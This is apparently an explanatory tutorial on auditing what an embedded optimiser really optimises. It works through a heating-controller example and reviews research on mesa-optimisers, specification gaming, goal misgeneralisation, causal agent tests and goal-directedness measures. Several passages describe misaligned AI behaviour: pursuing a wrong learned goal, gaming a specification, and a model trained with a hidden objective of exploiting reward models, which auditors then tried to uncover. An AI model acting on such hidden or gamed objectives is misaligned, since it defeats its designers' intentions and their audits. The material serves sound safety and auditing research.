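# Auditing the objective of an optimiser embedded in a larger system

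## Optimisers inside larger systems and what an audit asks

Many engineered systems contain an *embedded optimiser*, a component that selects its outputs because of how they score on an objective. For example, a heating controller weighs warmth against the electricity bill, a collision-avoidance unit compares manoeuvres, and a ranking algorithm orders posts by predicted clicks. The *objective* is the quantity that the optimiser acts to raise or lower. Economists tend to call it utility, machine-learning researchers reward or loss, and control engineers cost.

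Auditing the objective of such a component means locating it, working out what it optimises, comparing that with what people want from the whole system, and testing whether the behaviour stays safe when conditions change. A building's owner may know that the heating "saves energy" without knowing which software makes the hourly choice, or that the software minimises cost rather than energy use.

### Optimisers and fixed rules

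*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes most optimisation as searching a space of options, scoring each with a function, and choosing one that scores highly. (In that title, "embedded" describes an agent that is part of the world it acts on, rather than an optimiser inside a larger system.) An ordinary thermostat does not work this way. It switches the heating on below 20 °C and off above 22 °C. If the price of electricity triples overnight, the thermostat carries on as before because its rule does not include price. A controller that weighs price against warmth would calculate new scores and usually buy less heat.

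The thermostat still has a purpose, because somebody chose its thresholds with comfort in mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with a bottle cap, which holds water in but runs no search, because its designer did the searching. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs.

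Suppose an engineer works out in advance the best amount of heat for every temperature and price within some range, and stores the answers in a table. Within that range, a controller that looks up the table behaves exactly like one that solves the problem afresh each hour, yet only the solver is an optimiser in this strict sense. The two behave differently once the tariff leaves the range, or once the heater becomes less efficient and someone updates the solver's model of it. Causal tests exploit this difference by altering the consequences of an action and checking whether the choice changes too.

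No definition of optimisation is generally accepted. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define", and he listed rival definitions such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which credits a system with goals when doing so helps to predict it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same body of work, adds that it is hard to judge whether a given model is an optimiser, because there is no precise definition and neural networks are hard to interpret. An auditor can still ask how far the component's choices depend on the scores.

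### A heating controller

One small example is simple enough to check by hand. At the start of each hour a heating controller picks an amount of energy *e*, anywhere from 0 to 2 kWh, so as to minimise this cost in euros:

cost(*e*) = 0.30 × *e* + 0.10 × (*s* + *e* − 21)²

Here *s* is the temperature at the sensor when the hour begins. Electricity costs 0.30 euros per kWh. Each kWh warms both the room and the sensor by 1 °C, and the example ignores heat losses, so *s* + *e* is the sensor temperature after heating. The left-hand term is the electricity bill, and the right-hand term is a charge for discomfort, which grows with the square of the distance from 21 °C. An engineer had to choose the figure 0.10, which sets the charge in euros per squared degree.

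The household wants a comfortable room at low energy use. The formula uses the sensor temperature to represent comfort and the bill to represent energy use. Each is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended outcome.

### Optimisers by design and by training

An auditor can find the line of code that holds the heating controller's objective, but a trained component has no such line. Engineers write an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the component's parameters until its outputs score well. The learning algorithm is an optimiser, and the component it produces may or may not be one. For example, training selects an image classifier for low error, but classifiers generally do not search for anything when they label a picture.

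Sometimes a network does search. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a planning step into it, and suggest that training could produce a similar procedure without anyone designing it. They call a network that has learned to search in this way a *mesa-optimiser* (from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the learning algorithm that produced it the *base optimiser*. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. How likely training is to produce one depends on the task. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* notes that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search.

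An auditor needs to distinguish between what training selects a component *for* and what the component itself optimises, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution, which they intend only as evocative. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people pursue many other things, and some decide not to have children.

A slogan compresses the point into "utility ≠ reward", with "utility" standing loosely for whatever the trained component pursues. In standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the reward goes to the learning algorithm. The algorithm uses it to adjust the *policy*, the part that chooses actions. The policy makes each choice without consulting the reward, and engineers can switch the reward off after training without changing what the policy does. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the reward function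 out of the training code and report it as the objective of the finished system. (Some researchers use the same slogan for a different contrast, between an agent that seeks the reward signal itself and one that seeks some state of the world.)

### The intended, written and pursued objectives

Three things can differ in any such system. The *intended outcome* is what the people responsible for the whole system want it to achieve. The *written objective* is the formula, label or reward signal that engineers gave the component or trained it on. The *pursued objective* is the one that best explains what the component does, including in new conditions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws much the same distinction between the task the designer wants done, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system does.

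Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call behaviour *specification gaming* when it satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving what its designers intended, as when a student copies homework to get the right answers. The heating formula allows this, since a sensor that reads warmer than the room can produce a good score in a cold house. Researchers call the task of making the written objective match the intended outcome *outer alignment*.

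A component can also pursue a different objective from the one its designers wrote, even when the written one is good. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would give identical scores on these mazes, so nothing in training favours one objective over the other. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and red objects, and it has learned to seek red things, it will navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the learned objective match the written one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports competent pursuit of the wrong objective in several trained systems whose designers had made no error in the reward.

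In a hand-written controller, the written and pursued objectives usually differ little, though a unit error, such as entering the price in cents, will separate them. For a large language model, even the written objective is hard to state. Developers train such models in stages, each with its own objective, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the result as a blend of partly conflicting objectives. Successful inner alignment does not correct a badly written objective, because a system that satisfied its learning objective perfectly would, as the same paper stresses, still inherit every mistake in that objective.

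*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) writes *G*_H(π) for the score of a policy π on the stated human objective and *G*_S(π) for its score on the specified criterion, and points out that *G*_S ≠ *G*_H does not establish a defect that matters. If *G*_S were twice *G*_H, the scores would almost always differ, but they would rank all policies the same way, so optimising either would select the same behaviour. The auditor therefore needs to determine whether optimising *G*_S can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. If it can, the auditor has found a flaw in the criterion but cannot yet predict that the deployed system will act on it.

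Conversely, a failure in the larger system does not necessarily mean that the optimiser's objective is wrong. A cold room may come from a badly placed sensor (specification), a trained forecasting module that mispredicts how fast the house warms (learning), or a heater that delivers half the energy the controller commanded (execution). Rewriting the cost formula might fix the first problem, though moving the sensor would fix it more easily, and it would not fix the other two.

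The word "pursue" also needs a careful definition, because any object has an objective in a trivial sense. A brick, for example, always does best at behaving like that brick. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal when it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the system internally represents or desires the goal. They accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour, a problem known as *non-identifiability*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from training. The unfamiliar settings are the most important part of this definition because they can distinguish objectives that fit the same training behaviour. In the maze example, only a blue door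 can do this.

### What goes into an audit and what comes out

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors belong to it, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, do neither. An audit may be retrospective, examining a system's past behaviour, or prospective, testing the system before release or on situations that have not yet arisen. An audit of an objective usually needs both, because logs of ordinary operation rarely include situations in which two candidate objectives would lead to different behaviour.

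An auditor of the heating controller needs only the design brief, the source code, a log of temperatures and energy use, and a test bench for feeding in false sensor readings. For frontier AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more, including model internals, records of training and the computing power used for it, governance records and interviews with staff. Interviews and briefs matter especially for establishing the intended outcome, because no experiment on a controller can show whether the household would rather be warm or save money.

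The audit should produce a report stating its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about the heating controller that assumes a flat price of 0.30 euros per kWh would lapse on the day the supplier introduced hourly prices.

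Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors might test a system for three weeks through an API, a remote interface for sending queries, and report no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, auditors reproduce the company's own evaluations and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that the lowest level costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and the next a million or more, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. Even the second level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors.

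### How access limits the findings

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on what the system's owner lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in this table. The heating column applies that scheme to the example.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Heating controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
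| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | Sensor readings in, energy choices out | Prompts and replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information | The cost of each option considered | Probabilities of possible next words |
| White-box | The full internal workings | The running code | Weights, activations, the ability to retrain |
| Outside-the-box | Facts about development and deployment | Design brief, installation notes | Training data, training code, internal test results |

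Casper and colleagues classify access to source code as "outside-the-box" access. This suits neural networks, because the training code is not the mechanism that produces a trained network's outputs. The code of a hand-written controller directly determines what the controller does, so reading it counts as white-box access.

An auditor with only black-box access to a system cannot study its parts separately, and so cannot test an embedded optimiser on its own. If a safety cut-out stops all heating above 23 °C, for example, the auditor sees only the combined behaviour of the cut-out and the optimiser, and the optimiser may look more cautious than it is. There are also too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on which queries the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

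Cen and Alur nevertheless defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Query results are unambiguously evidence about the system under test, the same test still works after engineers replace the internals, and the owner need not reveal trade secrets. They concede that such tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much more access auditors need, since they think full access to the learning pipeline is often unnecessary.

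Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a *planted objective*, one installed deliberately so that they could check auditors' answers. The model had learned what reward models, the programs that score answers during training, rate highly, and it tended to do those things. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

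The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of white-box methods, because the successful teams also had the training data, which seems to have mattered more. Their breakthrough came when they found the few documents that had taught the model about reward models, and a simple semantic search could find those documents just as well as the interpretability tool the fastest team used. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

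A larger test suggests that access to a model's internals is less useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated investigator various tools to audit 56 language models with implanted behaviours. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target, which requires access only to its inputs and outputs. Models that had acquired their behaviour from synthetic documents were also easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Marks and colleagues relied partly on such documents, so their auditing game may have been easy. On this evidence, an auditor who must bargain for access to a trained model has reason to ask for the training data before the weights.

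## Finding the optimising component and the variable it optimises

For any behaviour, somebody could write a function that it maximises. The brick in the previous section, for example, maximises a function that rewards behaving like that brick. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to exclude functions written to fit the behaviour. An auditor who finds an objective that fits the logs has therefore learned very little about what the system optimises. A useful test has to do more than check fit, for example by disturbing the system or changing what its actions lead to.

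### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) considers whole physical systems without separating out their components. He calls a system an *optimising system* if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, despite disturbances along the way. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the right answer. Most programs would crash or return nonsense after such interference.

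A ball rolling in a valley also qualifies as an optimising system. Billiard balls do not, because moving one mid-roll changes where they come to rest, and a satellite does not, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because the target set (water inside the bottle) is no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

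By this definition, a house with an ordinary thermostat is an optimising system, at least in winter. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops, then returns to between 20 and 22 °C. So the definition covers components that follow fixed rules as well as those that search, and it doesn't specify which part of the house does the optimising.

Flint thinks the question of which component is optimising often has no answer. A tree will regrow after someone cuts it down to the base, but nobody can divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A person cannot earn money without a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimising for money. He would drop the concept of an optimiser and ask only whether the system as a whole optimises.

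The optimising component is usually easier to separate from the rest of the system in engineered systems than in trees. Flint allows for this with *retargetability*, a property a system has if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it otherwise as robust as before. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different spot, whereas no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. In the heating controller, changing the stored 21 to 18 would make the house settle 3 °C lower. An auditor can look for changes like this, but they don't isolate the optimising component, because interfering with almost any part of a system changes the outcome; a weaker heater, for example, would also leave the house colder.

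### Testing whether a decision rule adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises that last objection and proposes a causal test instead. It defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

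In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

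The model's three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of the position is the slipperiness of the ice (0.75), the mechanism of getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location (0.9), and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

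To change a mechanism, an experimenter changes it in every trial, so that the mouse has time to learn about the change. The experimenter then infers the mouse's decision rule from many trials after its habits have settled. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would alter the result of that trial but give the mouse no chance to adapt.

The experimenter first varies one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left. If the ice now reverses most of the mouse's moves, the mouse again learns to go left, because that is how it gets to the right. The experimenter therefore records a causal link from each of these mechanisms to the decision rule.

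These results do not yet show whether the mouse is after the cheese or after a position on the grid. To find out, the experimenter repeats the tests with some effects cut. Kenton and colleagues call a link from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. The rule still responds to the mechanism after the experimenter has stopped the variable from affecting anything further downstream.
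2. The rule no longer responds once the experimenter has stopped the decision itself from affecting anything.

The link from the cheese meets both conditions. It meets the first because nothing in the model lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut. It meets the second because, if the experimenter makes the ice so bad that the mouse lands left or right at random whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves. The link from the position fails the first condition. If the cheese turns up at random regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

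The second condition excludes things that change for purely physical reasons. A heat pump delivers less heat in a cold snap, and would do so even if nothing in the house depended on its heat.

The terminal links then show which component is optimising and which variable it optimises. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal link, and a *utility variable* if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utility variables connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. Here the choice is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility variable.

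### What the causal test assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct picture under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent acts optimally in every situation, after every intervention. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic function, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in a building or a company. Agents must choose between equally good rules in a fixed way. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal links, and each connected group of decisions and utility variables must belong to a single agent.

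That last assumption fails in cases an auditor might well encounter. If a robot and the person it assists share a utility variable, the procedure identifies them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only by changing how another agent decides.

Much weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision, but they allow some false positives. The model has to include the utility variable or a variable on the path to it, that variable must matter enough to shape behaviour, and the experimenter needs interventions that would change the best policy and that the system can respond to.

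The procedure can also separate two optimisers within one system. In *actor-critic* learning, the critic estimates the reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the best estimate. Kenton and colleagues model a single round of this. Suppose the experimenter changes how actions affect the environment. The critic's rule would adapt if it were free to, but if it is held fixed along with everything else, the actor's rule stays the same. The actor's utility variable is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, while the critic's is the accuracy of that estimate. A diagram that shows the critic as the only agent wrongly suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the environment or the reward. A diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent shows this incentive correctly, but in less detail.

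Another example is a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its users. The design was meant to remove any benefit from shifting people's opinions, and an incentive analysis (which reads an agent's incentives off a causal diagram) had found it safe. But if the developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram looks the same however the developers obtained the model.

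### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a unit that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the unit on whenever the room is cold, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is frozen and does not adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

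Including the creation process changes what the test measures. The agent from the previous section learned to seek red things in mazes where every door was red. If its developers retrained it in mazes with blue doors, still rewarding it for reaching doors, it would learn to go to the blue doors. Tested together, the training process and the policy therefore have reaching doors as their utility variable. The frozen policy would seek red objects in the same mazes. Testing the pair recovers the written objective, so an auditor who wants to find the pursued objective has to examine the frozen policy.

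Some frozen components adapt while running. A language model may stop using a command if its prompt includes a warning that the command now deletes files, even though its weights haven't changed. The relevant test is whether information about the change can reach the component and alter its choices.

### The test applied to the heating controller

In the heating controller, energy warms the room, the sensor reading depends on the room's temperature, and the cost depends on the sensor reading and the electricity bill. Suppose a technician can enter the price, the heater's output, the sensor's behaviour and the weight on discomfort as settings, and the controller solves the problem again each hour. With the original settings, the cost is lowest when the sensor reads 19.5 °C, because above that another kWh costs more than the discomfort it removes. Changing one setting at a time gives the following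 results, provided the solution lies within the limit of 2 kWh an hour.

| Setting changed | From | To | Sensor temperature after heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.5 °C |
| Price per kWh | €0.30 | €0.40 | 19.0 °C |
| Heater output per kWh | 1 °C | 0.5 °C | 18.0 °C |
| Weight on discomfort | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20.25 °C |

The controller's rule adapts every time, so the choice of energy is a candidate decision. The next step is to cut causal links, such as the one between the room temperature and the sensor reading. The auditor puts the sensor in a box that stays at 18.5 °C whatever happens in the room, and enters that fact in the settings. Heating now costs money without improving anything in the formula, so the controller buys no energy, whether the heater is strong or weak. The room temperature is therefore not a utility variable.

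The sensor reading and the bill are also instrumental. Replacing the cost with a constant makes every choice score the same, so the controller falls back on its default however the sensor reading or the price changes. Only the cost passes the test, because the rule responds to a change in the cost formula and stops responding if the energy chosen no longer affects either the room or the bill.

Kenton and colleagues warn that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the model. When the true utility variable is missing, the procedure labels the variables that feed into it as utilities instead. If the auditor leaves out the cost, the sensor reading and the bill get that label, which is still helpful. If the auditor also leaves out the sensor reading, the room temperature gets the label in its place, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the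 controller is optimising for a warm room. Experiments can reveal that the controller is optimising the proxy only if the proxy is in the model.

The test does not depend on how the controller computes its answers, so a lookup table with an entry for every combination of settings would pass. But if the engineer had fixed the price in the code, the controller would not respond to a new tariff, just as the thermostat does not, and only the controller and engineer together would adapt.

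### Scoring how well an objective predicts behaviour

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues offer a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance. Under this measure, a decision is more goal-directed towards a utility function the better it can be predicted by assuming that it optimises that function.

Turning the idea into a number requires a prediction for imperfect optimisers, since a clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids building in any further assumption. For a single decision *d* made in a situation *s*, these policies have the form

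π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β × E[*U* | *d′*, *s*])

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the option and β measures how reliably the system picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. If there are *n* options, then

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

with the average taken over the choices the system really makes. In words, MEG is how much better the best-fitting optimiser predicts the behaviour than a random guess does.

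In the worked example, another mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β makes the model policy go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 as well, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2. The average log-probability of its predictions is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

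Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the MEG score unchanged. It should, because a cost in cents selects the same behaviour as the same cost in euros. If the utility doubles, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. Fixing β at 1 would lose this property, and a mouse would seem more strongly directed at twice the cheese utility than at the original.

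The constant may also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The measure records only how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for a policy that does worse than random. An auditor needs a correction like this to tell a controller that minimises a variable from one that maximises it through a sign error.

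MEG is zero for anything the decision cannot affect. Otherwise, the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a larger problem offers more opportunity for evidence.

### When the utility function is unknown

When the auditor has no particular utility function in mind, as is often the case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG score over a class of candidates. The class is small in the mouse example, because a utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese can only rank getting it above, below or equal to not getting it. For larger problems, they train a neural network to represent the utility function, adjusting it to predict the behaviour better. Training may not find the best function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

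Both versions were tested on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as the policy became more random. The goal was then enlarged from one square to as many as four, with the policy kept optimal each time. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better. The function with the highest score was therefore narrower than the reward for which the policy was optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from behaviour, has the same ambiguity.

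MEG can also fail to separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables carries all of a decision's influence on a target, the decision's MEG score is at least as high for those variables as for the target. In the heating controller, the sensor reading and the bill carry all of the influence on cost, so the controller will score at least as high for that pair as for the cost. Cutting the links does show whether the pair or the cost is instrumental.

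A high MEG score also does not show that a system would adapt. A clockwork mouse that a magnet always pulls towards the cheese would score the full 0.69. MEG describes behaviour under the test conditions, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from ones that merely correlate with them. Even without such interventions, logs are not enough to compute MEG, because the auditor has to be able to run other policies in the same environment.

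MEG excludes utility functions tailored to a system's behaviour only if the auditor keeps the system's own actions out of the utility function. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would mean little. The auditor can also leave out too much, since a system strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure may get a low score.

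### Looking for the optimiser's influence on the past and future

Both methods so far look for the objective among the variables a decision affects, whereas Bostock's LessWrong post *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization* looks among those that come before it. The post's method compares how strongly a set of past variables influences a set of future variables when a candidate optimiser is free to respond and when its outputs are frozen.

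When a heating controller is running, the weather affects tonight's indoor temperature much less than it would if the controller's output were frozen. This weakening of an influence is Bostock's sign of optimisation. The controller also strengthens the influence of the dial on the wall, because turning the dial up has a large effect on tonight's temperature while the controller is running and none when its output is frozen. Bostock calls the past variables whose influence the optimiser amplifies its *utility-like* region. This region need not include an explicit utility function in the code.

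To find the optimiser, he suggests starting with a generous guess and moving variables out of it one at a time. If moving a variable out greatly shrinks the measured effects, that variable was probably part of the optimiser. He admits that this will not always work. He also conjectures that powerful optimisers have large effects of this kind and that an aligned AI's utility-like region must contain its creators.

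In a comment on the post, Steiner objected to the word "utility". Knowing which observations change an agent's behaviour reveals a lot about the agent, but not which function of those observations it uses to decide. For example, both teams in a football match respond to the position of the ball, but they want it in opposite goals.

Bostock replied that the ball belongs among the variables whose influence the players suppress. They keep forcing it towards a goal, so its current position is little help in predicting where it will be later. The position of the opponent's goal would be in the utility-like region for both teams.

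The reply handles the case of the ball but doesn't answer the objection. Each team attacks one goal and defends the other, so moving either goal would change how both teams play. The two teams' utility-like regions could therefore contain the same two goals even though their aims are opposed. Similarly, the price of electricity belongs to the heating controller's region whether the controller buys less heat when the price rises or, because of a sign error, buys more. An auditor can use the region to find where the optimiser gets its instructions, but to learn what those instructions make it do, the auditor has to change them and observe which way the outcome moves.

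### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not reveal any underlying property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern MEG directly. In one example, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In another, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so every strategy is equally good. MEG is zero when the decision cannot affect the outcome, but they object that zero is then also the highest available score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed.

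A defender of MEG can accept this. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for goals, so a system with a low score may still have them. An experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse is looking for cheese can put some in the grid.

The problem of *granularity* is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or food right now. Each extra condition gives a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between them. They add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, what is best for each depends on how the other decides, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

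One paper argues that looking inside the system would not help, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small linear networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers were then trained to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against methods that read a network's activations, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of classifier may explain the result.

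The central philosophical argument is that measures such as MEG rest on Dennett's view that a goal is whatever attribution helps to predict behaviour. Several attributions may predict behaviour equally well in different contexts, so accepting this view means giving up on finding one true goal.

Defenders can grant most of this, because both formal proposals include the caveat that their results depend on the choice of variables. That dependence does not make the results arbitrary. Two auditors who agree on the variables, the candidate functions and the environment will get the same MEG score, apart from estimation error, and the prediction behind the score can be wrong. For example, if the heating controller serves the sensor reading, it will leave a room cold when the sensor sits next to a lamp, which is easy to test.

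How finely an objective is specified matters less in an audit than in philosophy, because the auditor only has to distinguish objectives that would lead to different results for the people who depend on the system. Which kind of cheese a mouse prefers may never matter. But the auditor of a thermostat has to find out whether it keeps the room warm or only its sensor, because the household will soon notice the difference.

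Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful tools, provided that users state their modelling assumptions prominently and keep to settings where those assumptions suit. They prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents, though they concede that these may go out of date as people find new uses for the systems. An auditor who reports that the heating controller minimises its cost formula would state the assumptions by listing, next to that finding, the variables in the model, the settings the auditor changed and the range of each change.

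## Reviewing an objective that is written down

Once the auditor has established that the heating controller minimises its cost formula, they need to check the formula itself. They can do most of this without running the controller, by calculating which choices the formula favours and asking the household whether it wants those choices.

### Listing the terms

The auditor first lists the terms in the objective. For each term, the auditor records the unit, the data source, the weight, and the period over which the term counts.

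| Term | Unit | Data source | Weight | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | Euros | Energy requested, times the tariff | 1 | The current hour |
| Discomfort | Squared °C from 21 °C | One wall sensor | €0.10 per squared °C | The end of the current hour |

Reviewing the written objective reveals several weaknesses. It calculates the bill from the energy the controller requests, so the bill would be wrong if the heater delivered a different amount. It uses one sensor's reading as the temperature of the whole house. It penalises a room that is 1 °C too warm as much as one that is 1 °C too cold, and the penalty is the same whether the house is empty or full.

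The formula covers only one hour, so it undervalues warmth that lasts longer. At €0.30 per kWh, the controller stops heating at 19.5 °C, where the discomfort charge is 22.5 cents an hour. Another 1.5 kWh would cost 45 cents and, since the example ignores heat losses, remove that charge permanently. The extra heat would pay for itself in two hours, but the formula includes only one hour of savings. Real houses leak heat, so the payback would be slower, but the formula would still omit any benefit after the first hour.

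The auditor then separates hard limits from penalties. The only hard limit here is the heater's range of 0 to 2 kWh. Cold is only penalised, so the controller will accept any temperature if the electricity price is high enough. At €1.00 per kWh, it buys nothing until the sensor falls below 16 °C. If the household would never accept less than 16 °C, the engineer should make that a hard limit, which the controller applies before comparing costs. The code also needs a rule for when the heater cannot reach that limit. From 13 °C, for instance, full heating gets the room only to 15 °C.

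### Calculating the exchange rates

The weights in a formula set the rates at which one thing is traded for another, whether or not anyone chose those rates deliberately. In ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they determine how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to avoid one near-collision. In the heating formula, they determine how much cold is worth accepting to save a euro.

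If the room is *x* degrees below target, a little more heat reduces the discomfort charge at a rate of 2 × 0.10 × *x* euros per degree. Heating the room by one degree takes one kWh, so the controller stops when 0.20 × *x* equals the price per kWh. At €0.30, that happens at *x* = 1.5. If the room starts at 19 °C, 2 °C below target, the controller therefore uses only 0.5 kWh and leaves the room 1.5 °C below target.

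Few households would guess this from a formula that contains the number 21. A better way to set the weight is to ask them how large a shortfall they would accept at the current price, then divide the price by twice that shortfall. If they would accept half a degree at €0.30, the weight should be 0.30 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.30, three times the engineer's figure.

The auditor should also try extreme inputs. Suppose the household switches to an hourly tariff with prices that sometimes fall below zero. If the room starts at the target temperature, the controller overheats it by 0.25 °C at a price of −€0.05. At −€0.40 it overheats the room by 2 °C, running the heater at full power to earn 80 cents against a discomfort charge of 40 cents. With the weight at 0.30, it would still overheat the room by about 0.67 °C at −€0.40.

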